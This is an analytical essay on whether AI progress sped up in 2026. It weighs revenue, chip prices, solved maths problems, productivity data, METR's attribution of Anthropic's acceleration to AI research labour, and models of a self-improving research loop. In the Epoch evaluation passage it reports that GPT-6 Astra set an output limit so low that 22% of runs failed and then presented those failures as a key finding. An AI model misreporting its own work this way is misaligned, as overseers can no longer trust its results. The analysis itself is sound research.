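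OpenAI's data on its own work don't suggest a doubling either. Naam found that the length of real research tasks OpenAI's models could complete grew much more slowly from June to October than benchmark trends would predict. Another LessWrong commenter, Grendel1209 (2026), notes in *Grendel1209's Shortform* that OpenAI's researchers now use about ten times as much AI output as in July but each run hardly any more experiments. Grendel1209 argues that if AI had doubled Anthropic's pace, it should have sped up OpenAI too, because OpenAI's models are not far behind Anthropic's. The argument has some force, but the number of experiments is an imperfect measure of progress, because researchers with better tools might run fewer, more informative ones.

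## Do signs outside the benchmarks show the same speed-up?

Some signs do. The leading AI developers' revenue has grown by a larger factor each year since 2024, and in the second half of 2026 AI systems solved famous mathematics problems faster than ever before. But US productivity growth hasn't risen, and tests of AI on real jobs are too new to show whether the pace has changed.

Developers can train models for benchmarks and the easily checked tasks in them, so scores could start rising faster even if nothing else does. Training a model to win paying customers or prove a new theorem is harder, which makes revenue and new proofs a useful check on the scores. As with benchmarks, though, only a rise in the growth rate is evidence of acceleration.

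### Revenue

Todd considers revenue the hardest measure to game, because companies are unlikely to keep paying for tools that don't help them. Todd's figures for the frontier developers leave out Google's Gemini, whose revenue is hard to separate from the rest of Google's.

| Period | Growth factor per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 3.2 | 7.2 months |
| 2025 | 4.7 | 5.4 months |
| Early 2026, annualised | 8 | 4 months |

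Part of this acceleration comes from Anthropic's rising share of total revenue. Anthropic's revenue has been growing about tenfold a year and OpenAI's three- to fourfold, so the total grows faster as Anthropic's share rises, even if neither company's growth rate increases.

A rough calculation shows how much the mix of companies could explain. If OpenAI had grown exactly threefold every year and Anthropic exactly tenfold, Anthropic would have needed about 3% of their combined revenue at the start of 2024 for the total to grow 3.2-fold that year. The total would then have grown 3.6-fold in 2025 and 4.7-fold in 2026. Those rates rise by less than the real ones, so at least one of the companies probably sped up as well. Anthropic certainly did in the first three months of 2026, when its revenue tripled, an annualised growth rate of 81-fold. Todd doubted that this could last, because there wasn't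 enough computing capacity to serve so much new demand.

Revenue can also speed up for reasons that have little to do with how fast capabilities improve, such as a popular new product or higher prices. It lags behind capability, since firms take time to try a tool and buy it for all their staff. Some of the revenue growth in 2026 may therefore be a delayed result of the faster progress that began in 2024, so revenue is better evidence of that speed-up than of a second, more recent one.

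### The rental price of chips

The rent for an AI chip should depend on how much useful work it can do. An Nvidia H100 chip cost about $2 an hour to rent in early 2026, and Todd estimates that one can run about ten AI workers with GPT-5's abilities. If AI workers could fully replace office staff who cost $50 an hour, customers would compete for chips until the rent was far above $2.

The price of computation used to fall by about 30% a year, as each generation of chips became more efficient. In early 2026 it rose by 30% in four months. At the old rate it would have fallen by 11% in that time, so it ended up 46% above trend.

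The reversal is weak evidence about the pace of AI progress. A price rises when demand outgrows supply, which can happen because demand speeds up, supply slows down, or steadily growing demand finally overtakes supply. Todd suggests the cause may have been Claude Code and Cowork, two Anthropic products that could do an hour-long coding task for $0.30 when a person would charge $30. At that price difference, a tool will attract many customers at once when it becomes good enough to use, even if it improved gradually. Four months is also a short period, and Todd wasn't sure whether the rise was a blip.

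### Long-open problems in mathematics

Unsolved mathematics problems are a useful check because no developer could have trained a model on the answers. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* page on open problems, AI still found high-school mathematics challenging in mid-2024, and by the end of 2025 it was solving problems that only top experts were expected to solve. Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* lists AI results from 2026 that had eluded mathematicians for decades, beginning with OpenAI's disproof of the Erdős unit distance conjecture in May.

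*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) gives the most systematic count, ranking open maths problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 were resolved in the six months to early December 2026, more than in all the years from 1992 to 2025. The previous record for a single year was four. The rate rose from less than one a year on average to the equivalent of 64 a year. Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee working with the company's internal models, resolved the most famous of these problems, the Riemann hypothesis, on 20 November.

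*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave a model about 4,000 open math problems and, in October, published results on 372 of them. OpenAI counted 63% of those as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. Only 78 of the results were counterexamples, which a computer can sometimes find by searching. Most of the others proved or disproved a general statement.

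However, the number of problems solved depends on how many a company tries as well as on how good its model is. Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly that a typical result costs $100 to $1,000. If failed attempts cost about the same, OpenAI could have tried all 4,000 problems for at most about $4 million, which is little for a company of its size. Once a model has even a modest chance of success, it becomes worthwhile to try every problem, and the number solved jumps.

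Success rates would account for how many problems were tried, but the available rates cover different sets of problems, so they can't show whether the models were improving faster. OpenAI's rate was about 9% in October, lower than the 45% in one of its earlier announcements. In about August, a commenter on Understanding AI guessed that OpenAI had solved at most 1% to 5% of the conjectures it had tried. The same commenter noted that AI had solved 3 of the 50 problems in Epoch AI's benchmark of unsolved mathematics, and that those were mostly less interesting ones. That list is fixed, which should make it a better gauge, but in September Epoch AI changed its rule for crediting solutions that people and AI found together.

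Even the historical baseline is less reliable than it looks. Quanta Magazine (2026) describes a website that tracks problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. From the start of 2024 to August 2025, 111 of them went from "open" to "solved", but some had been solved years earlier and the solution had only just been noticed or checked. The count can therefore rise simply because more people are searching the literature. This matters much less for the 100 most discussed problems, because mathematicians are unlikely to overlook a proof of one of those.

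### Where no speed-up shows

Epoch AI tests models on its own staff's work, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could safely hand the task over. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models in the October round, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. They did better at clearly defined work like coding than at work that needs judgement. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented those failures as a key finding about the models it was testing.

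In November, according to Hong, Claude Fable 5.2 reached 82%, 17 points above the score of its developer's best model weeks earlier. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, the same as its predecessor in October. Two rounds are too few to show acceleration. The test may also understate progress, because removing tasks that models have mastered holds the average down. Epoch dropped a chart-making task after Fable 5.1 could produce an acceptable chart in one try most of the time.

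Models are also unreliable at things that people find easy. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tests models on 136 simple tasks, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. Each task has four versions. The five best models got 96% to 98% of the questions right on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when passing a task meant answering all four versions four times each without a mistake. About three-quarters of the wrong answers came from misreading images.

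The exam is itself a benchmark, though it tests what other benchmarks tend to leave out. It measures how reliable models are in late 2026, but without comparable results from 2024 or 2025, we can't tell whether reliability is improving faster than it used to. Scores on the strict standard did rise quickly between successive versions, from 49.7% for Fable 5.1 to 73.7% for Fable 5.2. But Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model from the first half of 2026 or shortly after had got wrong. This makes similar models look worse than they would on a random set of easy questions, so part of the later improvement may be an artefact of the selection.

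Productivity statistics go back far enough to show whether growth has sped up. According to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, output per hour in nonfarm businesses was 2.1% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. That is at the low end of the range for the past two years, so any acceleration in AI has not yet sped up productivity growth in the economy as a whole.

### How both can be true

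Steady improvement in AI can have no visible effect until AI becomes good enough for a particular task. This threshold can explain both a sudden burst of solved problems and a long wait for economic gains.

In an invented example, the difficulties of 100 open problems follow a bell curve with an average of 190 and a standard deviation of 10. An AI system solves every problem whose difficulty is below its ability, and its ability rises by exactly ten points a year.

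| Year | Ability | Solved so far | Newly solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 160 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 170 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 180 | 16 | 14 |
| 4 | 190 | 50 | 34 |
| 5 | 200 | 84 | 34 |
| 6 | 210 | 98 | 14 |

Like gains on a single benchmark, the last column rises sharply and then falls sharply, even though ability improves at a constant pace. Faster progress can produce the same pattern. The total would go from 2 to 50 in a single year if ability rose by 20 points a year, but also if it rose by 10 points a year and the problems were twice as close together in difficulty.

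Real open problems in mathematics are probably bunched together in difficulty. Mathematicians have already solved most of the problems they can, so the remaining ones start just above that level, and an AI that passes it may be able to solve many of them at once.

In ordinary work, a model often has to score near the top of the scale before it can replace a person. Hong and colleagues point out that a result that meets 65% of the requirements is still a failed task, because a person has to find and fix the mistakes. A model can therefore improve from 30% to 65% and then to 90% without replacing anyone. Once its score is high enough, people can start to automate the task, as Epoch has partly done in its daily work with the charts that Fable 5.1 learned to make.

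Reliability has a similar effect. Between Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2, the share of right answers on a single try rose about eight points, from 85.7% to 93.4%, while the share of tasks on which the model never failed rose 24 points. A business that can't tolerate any mistakes would see a much bigger change than one that checks every answer.

Firms also adopt tools slowly. If a capable model takes an average of two years to change how a company works, the productivity figures for 2026 mostly reflect the models of 2024. If the delay were the same for every firm, a speed-up would still be visible in the figures, only later. But when some firms take six months and others take five years, their gains are spread over time, and a sharp change in capability shows up as a gradual rise in productivity.

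Progress is uneven between fields too. On the sub-indices that Lee reports, GPT-6 Astra scored 170 in mathematics and 164 in software engineering. If the two scales are comparable, that gap is about five months of progress at the frontier's usual pace. Even spectacular progress in mathematics has little immediate effect on the economy. In an update to *The Mathocalypse* (2026), the computer scientist Aaronson knew of no direct practical use for any of OpenAI's October results, but expected some of their ideas to become useful once people understood them.

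The effects on business are just as uneven. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) introduce a test covering fields such as chip design, finance and cybersecurity, and deliberately leave out government and real estate. They expect AI's impact to become even more concentrated because, for many tasks, the best models already cost more than they are worth. National averages dilute such gains. If AI raised output per hour by 20% over two years in activities that make up 5% of the economy, it would add only half a percentage point a year to productivity growth, which ordinary variation between quarters could easily hide.

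### Which signs are hardest to explain without acceleration?

The productivity figures are compatible with almost any pace of recent AI progress, so they are weak evidence for or against a speed-up. The chip price data are also ambiguous and cover too short a period.

The mathematics results are more dramatic. The threshold effect probably accounts for much of the burst, but it may not account for all of it. Suppose ability in mathematics rose at the public frontier's usual 14 points a year while the number of solved problems went from 2 to 34 in six months. The standard deviation of the difficulties would then have to be about four points instead of ten, so the middle two-thirds of the problems would span only seven months of progress. That seems narrow for a list that runs up to the Riemann hypothesis. Bunching explains why many problems are just beyond human reach, but not why the hardest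 ones would be only slightly harder than the rest. So mathematical ability may well have risen faster than usual in 2026, unless companies put much more effort into open problems than before. OpenAI could help settle this by giving the same 4,000 problems to its older models, with the same budget for each.

Revenue is harder to explain by thresholds, because its growth factor has been rising. In the invented example, the total number of solved problems grows eightfold from year two to year three, then about threefold, then less than twofold. Percentage growth is also fastest at the start when a product spreads along an S-shaped adoption curve. If progress were steady, either process should have slowed revenue growth from its 3.2-fold rate in 2024. Instead, growth rose to 4.7-fold and then to about 8-fold, and the shift towards Anthropic accounts for only part of the increase.

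Revenue is therefore the best evidence outside the benchmarks that useful capability has been growing faster, although new products or higher prices could explain the rest of the increase. The last figure also depends on a few months in which Anthropic's sales grew faster than any company could sustain. As on the capability indices, much of the acceleration comes from Anthropic. If its growth falls to OpenAI's rate once it has little market share left to take, total revenue growth will slow even if the models keep improving as fast as before.

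## How much of the recent speed-up comes from AI doing AI research?

AI's own work is probably the largest cause of the recent speed-up at Anthropic. METR attributes roughly 80% of the current acceleration to it. But part of that 80% may come from Anthropic running more experiments, and outsiders can't check most of METR's evidence.

### What drives AI progress

Besides training compute, the inputs that matter most to AI progress are R&D compute, human researchers and AI labour. R&D compute is used to run experiments that test research ideas. Human researchers come up with the ideas, write the code and interpret the results, and AI labour is the share of that work that models do. AI uplift is the factor by which AI tools multiply researchers' output, so an uplift of two lets a researcher do two days' work in one.

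More training compute improves a model directly. Researchers, AI labour and R&D compute improve it indirectly, by producing better methods.

The cause of a speed-up affects how long it can last. A company can keep buying more chips only while it has the money, and *METR Time Horizons* says the current scale-up can continue for only a few more years, because continuing after 2030 would cost trillions of dollars. AI labour improves with each new model, so a speed-up that comes from it could outlast the growth in spending if the improvements are large enough.

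### METR's estimate

Bot Mutiny reports that METR guesses most of Anthropic's current acceleration, perhaps about 80%, is due to AI, but calls this judgement substantially uncertain. If Anthropic is now progressing 1.9 times as fast as before, AI would account for 0.72 of the extra 0.9. Without AI, Anthropic would be progressing about 1.2 times as fast as before.

Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for this attribution, as Cotra points out. The public part of the case is largely an argument by elimination, which starts by ruling out faster growth in training compute. METR is confident that this was not the cause. Training compute may still have grown a lot, but if it tripled every year both before and after October 2025, it contributed the same amount to progress each year and can't explain why progress sped up.

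That leaves better methods, which could come from more people, more AI labour or more R&D compute. METR saw internal data on headcount and AI use that might help separate these sources, but the public version doesn't break the data down by stage of model training.

The 80% also applies only to the pace in autumn 2026. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that other factors probably played a larger role in late 2025. The measured 1.9-fold speed-up is an average over the year since October 2025, so AI's share of it could well be below 80%.

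METR doesn't think models are doing the research alone. According to Bot Mutiny, models can't yet produce major advances in the key parts of model training without human help, though Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life". Most of AI's contribution must therefore come from making people more productive.

### Why faster coding does much less for overall progress

Suppose a research project takes 100 hours. The researcher spends 50 writing code, 20 deciding what to try and interpreting the results, and 30 waiting for experiments to finish.

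| | Coding | Thinking | Waiting | Total hours | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 50 | 20 | 30 | 100 | 1.0 |
| Coding ten times as fast | 5 | 20 | 30 | 55 | 1.8 |
| Coding takes no time at all | 0 | 20 | 30 | 50 | 2.0 |
| Coding ten times as fast, thinking twice as fast | 5 | 10 | 30 | 45 | 2.2 |
| Coding ten times as fast, experiments twice as fast | 5 | 20 | 15 | 40 | 2.5 |

Making coding ten times as fast makes the whole project only 1.8 times as fast, and even instant coding would only double its speed. Waiting becomes the main bottleneck, rising from 30% of the project's time to 55%, so extra computing power for experiments becomes much more valuable.

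The effect on overall AI progress is smaller still, because training compute contributes too. If better methods and training compute each provided half of the old pace, research that goes 1.8 times as fast raises overall progress to 0.5 × 1.8 + 0.5 = 1.4 times the old pace. A tenfold gain in coding speed would then make AI progress 40% faster.

The example somewhat exaggerates the bottleneck, since people can work on something else while an experiment runs.

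### Does R&D compute deserve part of the credit?

A more flexible model, which the researcher Ryan Greenblatt proposed, lets labour and computation partly replace each other:

pace of progress ∝ labour^0.55 × (R&D compute)^0.45.

Doubling both inputs doubles the pace of progress in methods, while doubling only labour, which includes people and AI, raises it by 46%.

*R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses this formula to challenge METR's attribution. To speed up progress 1.9-fold through labour alone, Anthropic would need about 3.2 times as much labour as on the old trend (1.9^(1/0.55)). But a company whose researchers have many more ideas ready to test has a strong incentive to give them more R&D compute. If R&D compute rises in step with labour, each needs to be only 1.9 times what it would have been on the old trend.

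In that case, labour accounts for 55% of the joint increase and R&D compute for 45%. Applying that split to METR's 80% attributes 44% of the acceleration to AI labour and 36% to R&D compute, leaving 20% for other causes. AI labour then multiplies the pace by 1.33, R&D compute by 1.26 and everything else by 1.14, for a combined factor of 1.9.

METR's public statements are compatible with this, since it ruled out faster growth in training compute but not in R&D compute. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of Tadepalli's post, also quotes an Anthropic researcher who says they are "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute". METR doesn't seem to have replied, but it reported seeing no significant bottleneck in experiment compute over the next twelve months, which Tadepalli takes to mean that Anthropic can add more.

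The 44% estimate depends on several assumptions, the weakest of which is that each extra unit of R&D compute costs the same as the last. The cost probably rises, because Anthropic has to buy more chips or divert them from training and serving customers. A company facing rising costs would add less compute, so AI would account for a larger share of the speed-up. Tadepalli calculates that AI's share reaches 80% only if the marginal cost rises about 2.5-fold with every doubling of R&D compute.

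Anthropic might also have been slow to reallocate its chips. For AI to account for 80% of the speed-up, the company would have to have made less than a third of the best adjustment after a full year, which Tadepalli finds hard to believe of a company that constantly makes decisions about compute. A different formula could also support METR's figure, such as one with exponents of 0.9 for labour and 0.1 for R&D compute. But Epoch AI estimates that companies spend less on staff than on R&D compute, which would be strange if labour mattered nine times as much.

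Both thresholds follow from the formula only if labour and R&D compute caused all of the acceleration. If a fifth of it had other causes, as in the 44/36/20 split, AI's share is 64% under the same assumptions, and it reaches 80% only if R&D compute stayed on its old trend.

Still, METR and Tadepalli could both be right, because "due to AI" has two meanings. If Anthropic gave researchers more R&D compute only because AI had made them more productive, then the extra compute, and therefore the whole 80%, was in one sense due to AI. Tadepalli's split is more useful to a regulator who wants to know what limiting R&D compute would achieve. On these numbers, holding R&D compute to its old trend would have reduced the speed-up from 1.9-fold to about 1.5-fold.

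The main gap in the argument is that Tadepalli infers the increase in R&D compute from Anthropic's incentives, without data on how much the company used.

### What researchers report

Cotra estimates that researchers need a much larger uplift than 3.2 to double overall progress, because the formula covers only methods. With training compute on its old trend, methods have to improve two to three times as fast. Cotra gives labour and R&D compute equal weight, so labour has to rise by the square of that, or four to nine times. It then has to keep rising, because faster research uses up the easy ideas faster. Cotra therefore puts the uplift needed today at about tenfold, close to the twelvefold uplift that Anthropic staff informally report.

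The agreement is less reassuring than it looks, because people are bad at judging their own uplift. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April. The median respondent claimed to do tasks three times as fast with AI, but to produce only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on the question's wording. Speed can rise more than value because people use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped, such as building a dashboard that would have taken days without AI and doesn't matter much.

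Even the value figures may be too high. METR examined seven people who had claimed at least tenfold gains on two or more questions. It could see public work from two of them and was confident that both were exaggerating. METR's own employees, who know the research on this kind of overestimation, reported the smallest gains of any group.

Anthropic's earlier surveys were smaller. The ones in the system cards for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 had fewer than 20 respondents, and the one for Mythos Preview was a Slack poll of 130 people. METR criticised the survey in Anthropic's February risk report for its sample size, framing and coarse answer options. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a negative one. The company used that survey to argue that the risk from automated research was very low, so small surveys can mislead in either direction.

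### What trials measured

Randomised trials can measure AI's effect on productivity without relying on people's impressions. In METR's first trial, from February to June 2025, experienced open-source developers listed their tasks, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. The developers took 19% longer when they were allowed to use AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). They had overestimated its benefit by about 40 percentage points.

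That result is now mainly of historical interest because the tools have changed so much. METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. With AI, the ten developers who had also been in the first trial needed 18% less time and the 47 new developers needed 4% less, though both confidence intervals included zero effect.

These figures probably understate the gain. Some developers refused to join because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, and between 30% and 50% of participants kept some tasks out of the trial for the same reason. One developer finished none of the tasks that had to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made recruiting harder. It now treats the results as only very weak evidence of how much AI speeds developers up.

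METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot from November, avoids much of this problem by giving every participant AI. Participants had eight hours to make a model-training script run faster, using either Opus 4.6 or Claude Fable 5, which came out only about four months later. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. The pilot covered only one task, and an easily measured one, but it is direct evidence that uplift grows with better models.

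### Eight times as much code

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. METR researcher Kwa (2026) argues that, under standard economic assumptions, this implies a more than twofold uplift from coding agents alone.

The simplest version of the calculation treats coding as half of a researcher's work and multiplies the square root of code output by the square root of everything else. If code output rises eightfold and nothing else changes, research output rises by a factor of √8, or about 2.8. If R&D compute stays on its old trend, Greenblatt's formula then implies that methods improve 1.8 times as fast.

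Others at METR disagree with Kwa, mainly about whether a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. In the 2025 trial, developers wrote somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. If AI-written code is 1.8 times as long for the same function, the real increase is 4.4-fold and the uplift falls to 2.1. If half of what remains is barely useful, the uplift is only 1.5. Some of the new code also goes into products and may not help research.

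### Can AI choose the experiments?

Writing code faster helps less and less once deciding what to test becomes the bottleneck. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured skill at choosing experiments separately from coding. A model or one of 24 human experts designed experiments for eight open-ended AI research tasks, and the same AI coding agent ran all of them. Each attempt had up to 40 hours on one H100 chip. The researchers compared the models with the best human attempt on each task.

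To reach the same result, the experts needed 2.3 times as much computation as Claude Opus 5.5 (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37), which did the work at about a thirtieth of the cost. In Greenblatt's formula, choosing experiments 2.3 times as efficiently has the same effect as having 2.3 times as much R&D compute, which would raise the pace of progress by about 45%. This also makes Tadepalli's split less clear, because some of what looks like the effect of extra compute could come from AI using existing compute better.

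The efficiency of the best models has doubled every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. The quality of their final results has not accelerated, doubling every 14.6 months throughout. Part of the difference could arise because results improve more slowly late in a task, which makes a small gain in quality look like a large saving in computation. For example, if an expert spends the last 20 of 40 hours gaining 5%, a model whose results are slightly better at every stage can reach the expert's final score in half the time.

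On the three-month trend, models would have overtaken the experts only around June 2026. Little of Anthropic's speed-up before then can therefore have come from models having better judgement than the experts, although a weaker model can still help a researcher.

Jaffe and Sherburn also chose tasks with quick feedback and clear scores. Much research starts with a choice between proposals that nobody can test quickly, and models seem worse at making that choice. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models which of two AI safety proposals was better. Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers' verdicts 60% of the time. Guessing would result in 50% agreement, and other human researchers were estimated to agree 77% of the time.

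### Which uplift fits the measured speed-up?

Greenblatt's formula converts these uplift estimates into a pace of overall progress. As before, the table assumes that better methods accounted for half of the old pace and that training compute stays on its old trend.

| AI uplift | Basis | Overall pace with R&D compute on its old trend | Overall pace with R&D compute rising in step |
|---|---|---|---|
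| 1.4 | METR's survey, lowest median for value | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| 2 | METR's survey, highest median for value | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| 2.8 | Anthropic's code output, taken at face value | 1.4 | 1.9 |
| 12 | Informal reports from Anthropic staff | 2.5 | 6.5 |

An uplift of 2.8 matches the measured 1.9-fold speed-up if R&D compute rose in proportion. Without extra R&D compute, the uplift would have to be about 6.5, and only the staff reports support a figure that high. The calculation leaves out the growing difficulty of finding new ideas, which Cotra uses to reconcile a tenfold uplift with only a doubling of progress. METR surveyed people outside Anthropic in the spring, when they had weaker models than Anthropic's staff have now.

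A moderate uplift combined with more R&D compute therefore seems somewhat more likely than a huge uplift alone, which favours Tadepalli's division of the credit over attributing the full 80% to AI labour. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much of the company's research AI performs and how the company allocates its compute, and gives a snapshot of both. Anthropic could largely settle the question by publishing the same figures going back to early 2025, which would show whether R&D compute rose along with AI labour.

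## Will the acceleration compound, hold steady or fade?

AI will probably speed up AI research further in 2027, because newer models help researchers more than older ones did. Overall progress is much less certain to keep accelerating after that. This depends on how much research AI can do without more chips, and on whether skill at AI research carries over to other work. Forecasters who have read the same evidence disagree by more than a decade.

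### The feedback loop

Better models do more research, which produces still better models. But progress may not speed up, because researchers tend to make the easy discoveries first and each later improvement takes more work. Which effect is stronger depends on *r*, the number of times software quality doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Software quality means how much useful work AI can do on a given set of chips, and cumulative effort means all the research done so far.

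The table shows four simulated rounds of the loop. In this simple model, AI does all the research, the number of chips stays fixed, and software that is twice as good does research twice as fast. At the start, AI would need 12 months to match all past research. Each round ends when cumulative research effort has doubled, and the improved models take over only then.

| Round | Months, *r* = 0.7 | Quality afterwards, *r* = 0.7 | Months, *r* = 1.3 | Quality afterwards, *r* = 1.3 |
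|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.0 | 1.6 | 12.0 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 14.8 | 2.6 | 9.7 | 6.1 |
| 3 | 18.2 | 4.3 | 7.9 | 14.9 |
| 4 | 22.4 | 7.0 | 6.4 | 36.8 |

Each round requires twice as much research as the one before. If *r* is 1, the models also get twice as fast each round, so every round takes 12 months. If *r* is 0.7, they get only 1.6 times as fast, so the rounds grow longer. If *r* is 1.3, they get 2.5 times as fast, so the rounds grow shorter. Infinitely many rounds would then fit into about 64 months, which is hyperbolic growth, though some practical limit would end it sooner.

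Progress can stay fast with *r* below 1 if the number of chips keeps growing. If it doubles every year and *r* is 0.7, the growth of software quality settles at about 2.3 doublings a year. Adding the one doubling from chips makes research effort grow by 3.3 doublings a year, and multiplying that by 0.7 gives 2.3 again. The pace would hold steady as long as the number of chips kept doubling every year.

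Cotra points out that without faster growth in chips or staff, a higher pace of progress can be sustained only if the uplift from AI keeps rising. If the uplift levelled off, Anthropic's progress would gradually slow down again.

### Is *r* above 1?

*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion* compares how fast AI software has improved with how fast research effort, approximated by the number of human researchers, had to grow to sustain that improvement. It finds that software has probably improved faster, so the ratio of the two rates, *r*, is probably above 1. In its model, the first AI systems able to fully automate AI development could produce dramatically better ones within months, even with fixed computing power.

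The inputs to this calculation are very uncertain. Ho and colleagues estimated that methods improved sixfold a year, which amounts to 2.6 doublings of software quality. If research effort also doubled every year, *r* would be 2.6. But their range runs from no improvement to fiftyfold, so *r* could be anywhere from 0 to 5.6 even if we knew that effort doubled every year.

Counting only people also makes the loop look stronger than it is. Past researchers had more chips to experiment with each year, and some of the improvement came from those chips. A loop that runs on a fixed number of chips would lack that source of progress.

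### Could a shortage of chips stop the loop?

Greenblatt's formula gives a rough idea of how much chips matter. If R&D compute stays fixed, each doubling of labour counts as only 0.55 of a doubling of research effort. The loop then speeds up only if 0.55 × *r* is above 1, so *r* has to be above about 1.8. With *r* at 1.3, the loop that sped up in the table would slow down.

The estimate of *r* changes too. Suppose the number of researchers doubled every year and their R&D compute quadrupled. By the same formula, research effort grew by 1.45 doublings a year, so 2.6 doublings of software quality imply an *r* of 1.8, almost exactly the new threshold. These growth rates are invented, but they show how a loop that looks explosive when we count only people can be close to the threshold once we include compute.

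A threshold of 1.8 is probably too strict, because better software also lets researchers do more with the same chips. More efficient training means many experiments take less compute, and Jaffe and Sherburn found that Claude Opus 5.5 needed less than half as much computation as human experts to reach the same result. If software improvements multiplied effective R&D compute as much as they multiplied labour, the threshold would fall back to 1.

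However, the formula assumes that extra labour always helps, which may not be true. In the invented 100-hour project from the previous section, experiments took 30 hours, so even instant coding and thinking could make the project only 3.3 times as fast. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) finds it plausible that compute will impose a similar limit, capping the speed-up at several times today's pace. The pace of progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled, which is still below such a cap.

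The doubling does count against a more extreme view, that extra labour barely helps unless compute grows faster too. In the first version of his post, on 12 November, Davidson wrote that the doubling ruled this view out, but he was more cautious in the version he published six days later. His caution seems right, because if Tadepalli is correct that Anthropic's R&D compute also grew faster than before, the doubling doesn't show what extra labour can do without faster compute growth.

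METR saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks over the next twelve months, and Mowshowitz adds that METR observed no strong diminishing returns. This makes further acceleration in 2027 more likely. But METR isn't confident about it, and Anthropic redacted the analysis of several specific bottlenecks, so outsiders can't judge how thorough the search was. A limit that only matters at three or four times the old pace might also not be visible yet.

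Some obstacles have little to do with the number of experiments. Davidson notes that certain methods may work only in very large training runs. If so, AI researchers couldn't benefit from them until someone built enough chips. *Takeoff speeds presentation at Anthropic* adds that developers may have to retrain each new model from scratch. If a training run takes three months, each round of the loop must take at least that long, however quickly AI finds the improvements. According to the presentation, none of these bottlenecks is decisive.

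### Why progress might slow down

Part of the faster progress since 2024 may have come from scaling up reinforcement learning faster than total training compute, which cannot continue for long. Reinforcement learning began as a tiny share of training compute, so developers could multiply it many times without adding much to the total. If it started at 1% and grew tenfold a year while the total grew threefold, its share would rise to 3%, 11% and 37% over three years. Another tenfold increase would take more compute than the whole budget, so after that reinforcement learning could grow only about as fast as the total. If every tenfold increase adds the same amount of capability, the yearly gain from reinforcement learning would then fall by about half.

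Computation at answering time faces a different limit, because a developer pays for training once, but a model that reasons for longer costs more every time someone uses it. On the coding task that Todd priced at $0.30 for AI and $30 for a person, a hundredfold increase in computation would make the AI as expensive as the person. Cheaper chips and more efficient models can postpone this point, but developers can't keep multiplying the length of answers as they did when reasoning models were new.

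The philosopher Toby Ord argues that recent gains have come mainly from models using more computation while answering, which would mean that progress soon returns to its pre-2024 pace. Ryan Greenblatt disputes this. Ward and colleagues found that time horizons grew slowly when models didn't write out their steps, which fits Ord's view. But GPT-6 Astra's horizon without written steps was far above what that trend predicted, so longer answers can't explain all of the recent progress.

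Money, power and chip factories also limit growth, since none can multiply as quickly as reinforcement learning did at first. METR found that faster growth in training compute didn't cause Anthropic's acceleration, but compute's ordinary growth still contributes to progress. If training compute provided half of the old pace and then grew only half as fast, progress would slow from 1.9 times the old pace to about 1.65 times, even if better methods kept arriving just as quickly.

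No slowdown had appeared by autumn 2026, when the most capable public models were on or slightly above the trend since 2024. That isn't strong evidence that reinforcement learning can keep producing gains at the same rate, because AI's growing help with research could have hidden a decline in those gains. If so, the pace of progress will depend more and more on how much AI speeds up AI research.

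### Cotra's extrapolation

Cotra concluded in November 2026 that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. The extrapolation starts from the roughly tenfold uplift that Cotra thinks researchers need for overall progress to double. With that uplift, they would do a year's work in little more than a month, and better models would shorten the time further. Cotra compares this uplift to every researcher living ten days for each day that passes outside. Hiring ten times as many people would achieve much less, because a team's output doesn't grow in proportion to its size.

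Cotra calls the tenfold figure very uncertain and didn't see the unredacted METR report. The result also depends heavily on the word "compounds", as a rough calculation shows. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) takes METR's findings to mean that AI alone had raised the pace of progress to 1.7 times its historical level by November. One version of their model uses 1.2 times for May. On these estimates, AI's extra contribution rose from 0.2 to 0.7 times the historical pace in six months. The table extends that rise in three ways.

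| AI's extra contribution after November 2026 | Pace in May 2027 | Pace in November 2027 | Progress over the year, in years at the old pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 0.7 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Grows by 0.5 every six months | 2.2 | 2.7 | 2.2 |
| Multiplies by 3.5 every six months | 3.5 | 9.6 | 4.1 |

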